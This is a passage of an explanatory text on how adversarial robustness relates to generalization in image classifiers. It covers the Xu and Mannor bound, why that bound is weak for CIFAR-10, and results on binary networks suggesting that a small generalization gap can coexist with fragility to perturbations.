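There is a proven link between robustness and overfitting, but it runs from robustness to a smaller gap. Liu and colleagues compare their bounds with one that Xu and Mannor proved in 2012. Suppose someone divides all possible labelled images into *K* regions, and the network's error measure lies between 0 and 1. Suppose also that this error differs by at most ρ between any training image and any other image in the same region. Then, with probability at least 1 - δ,

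$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2K \ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \rho$$

If the network does well on a training image and on everything near it, it will also do well on new images in that region. The reverse doesn't follow, because a small gap between average errors on training and new images doesn't rule out an adversarial example close to every one of those images.

The bound is also very weak for images. Splitting each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image into just a dark half and a bright half produces 2^3,072 regions, so no realistic number of training images would make the bound informative.

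Binary networks on ImageNet seem to have a small generalization gap but little robustness to input perturbations. Hubara and colleagues' networks had similar errors on training and held-out images, while the binary ResNet-18s in ARBiBench lost all their accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.03. These were different networks, so measuring both properties in the same networks would be a better test. The combination is still plausible because reducing overfitting does not necessarily remove the fragile but useful features that Ilyas and colleagues studied.
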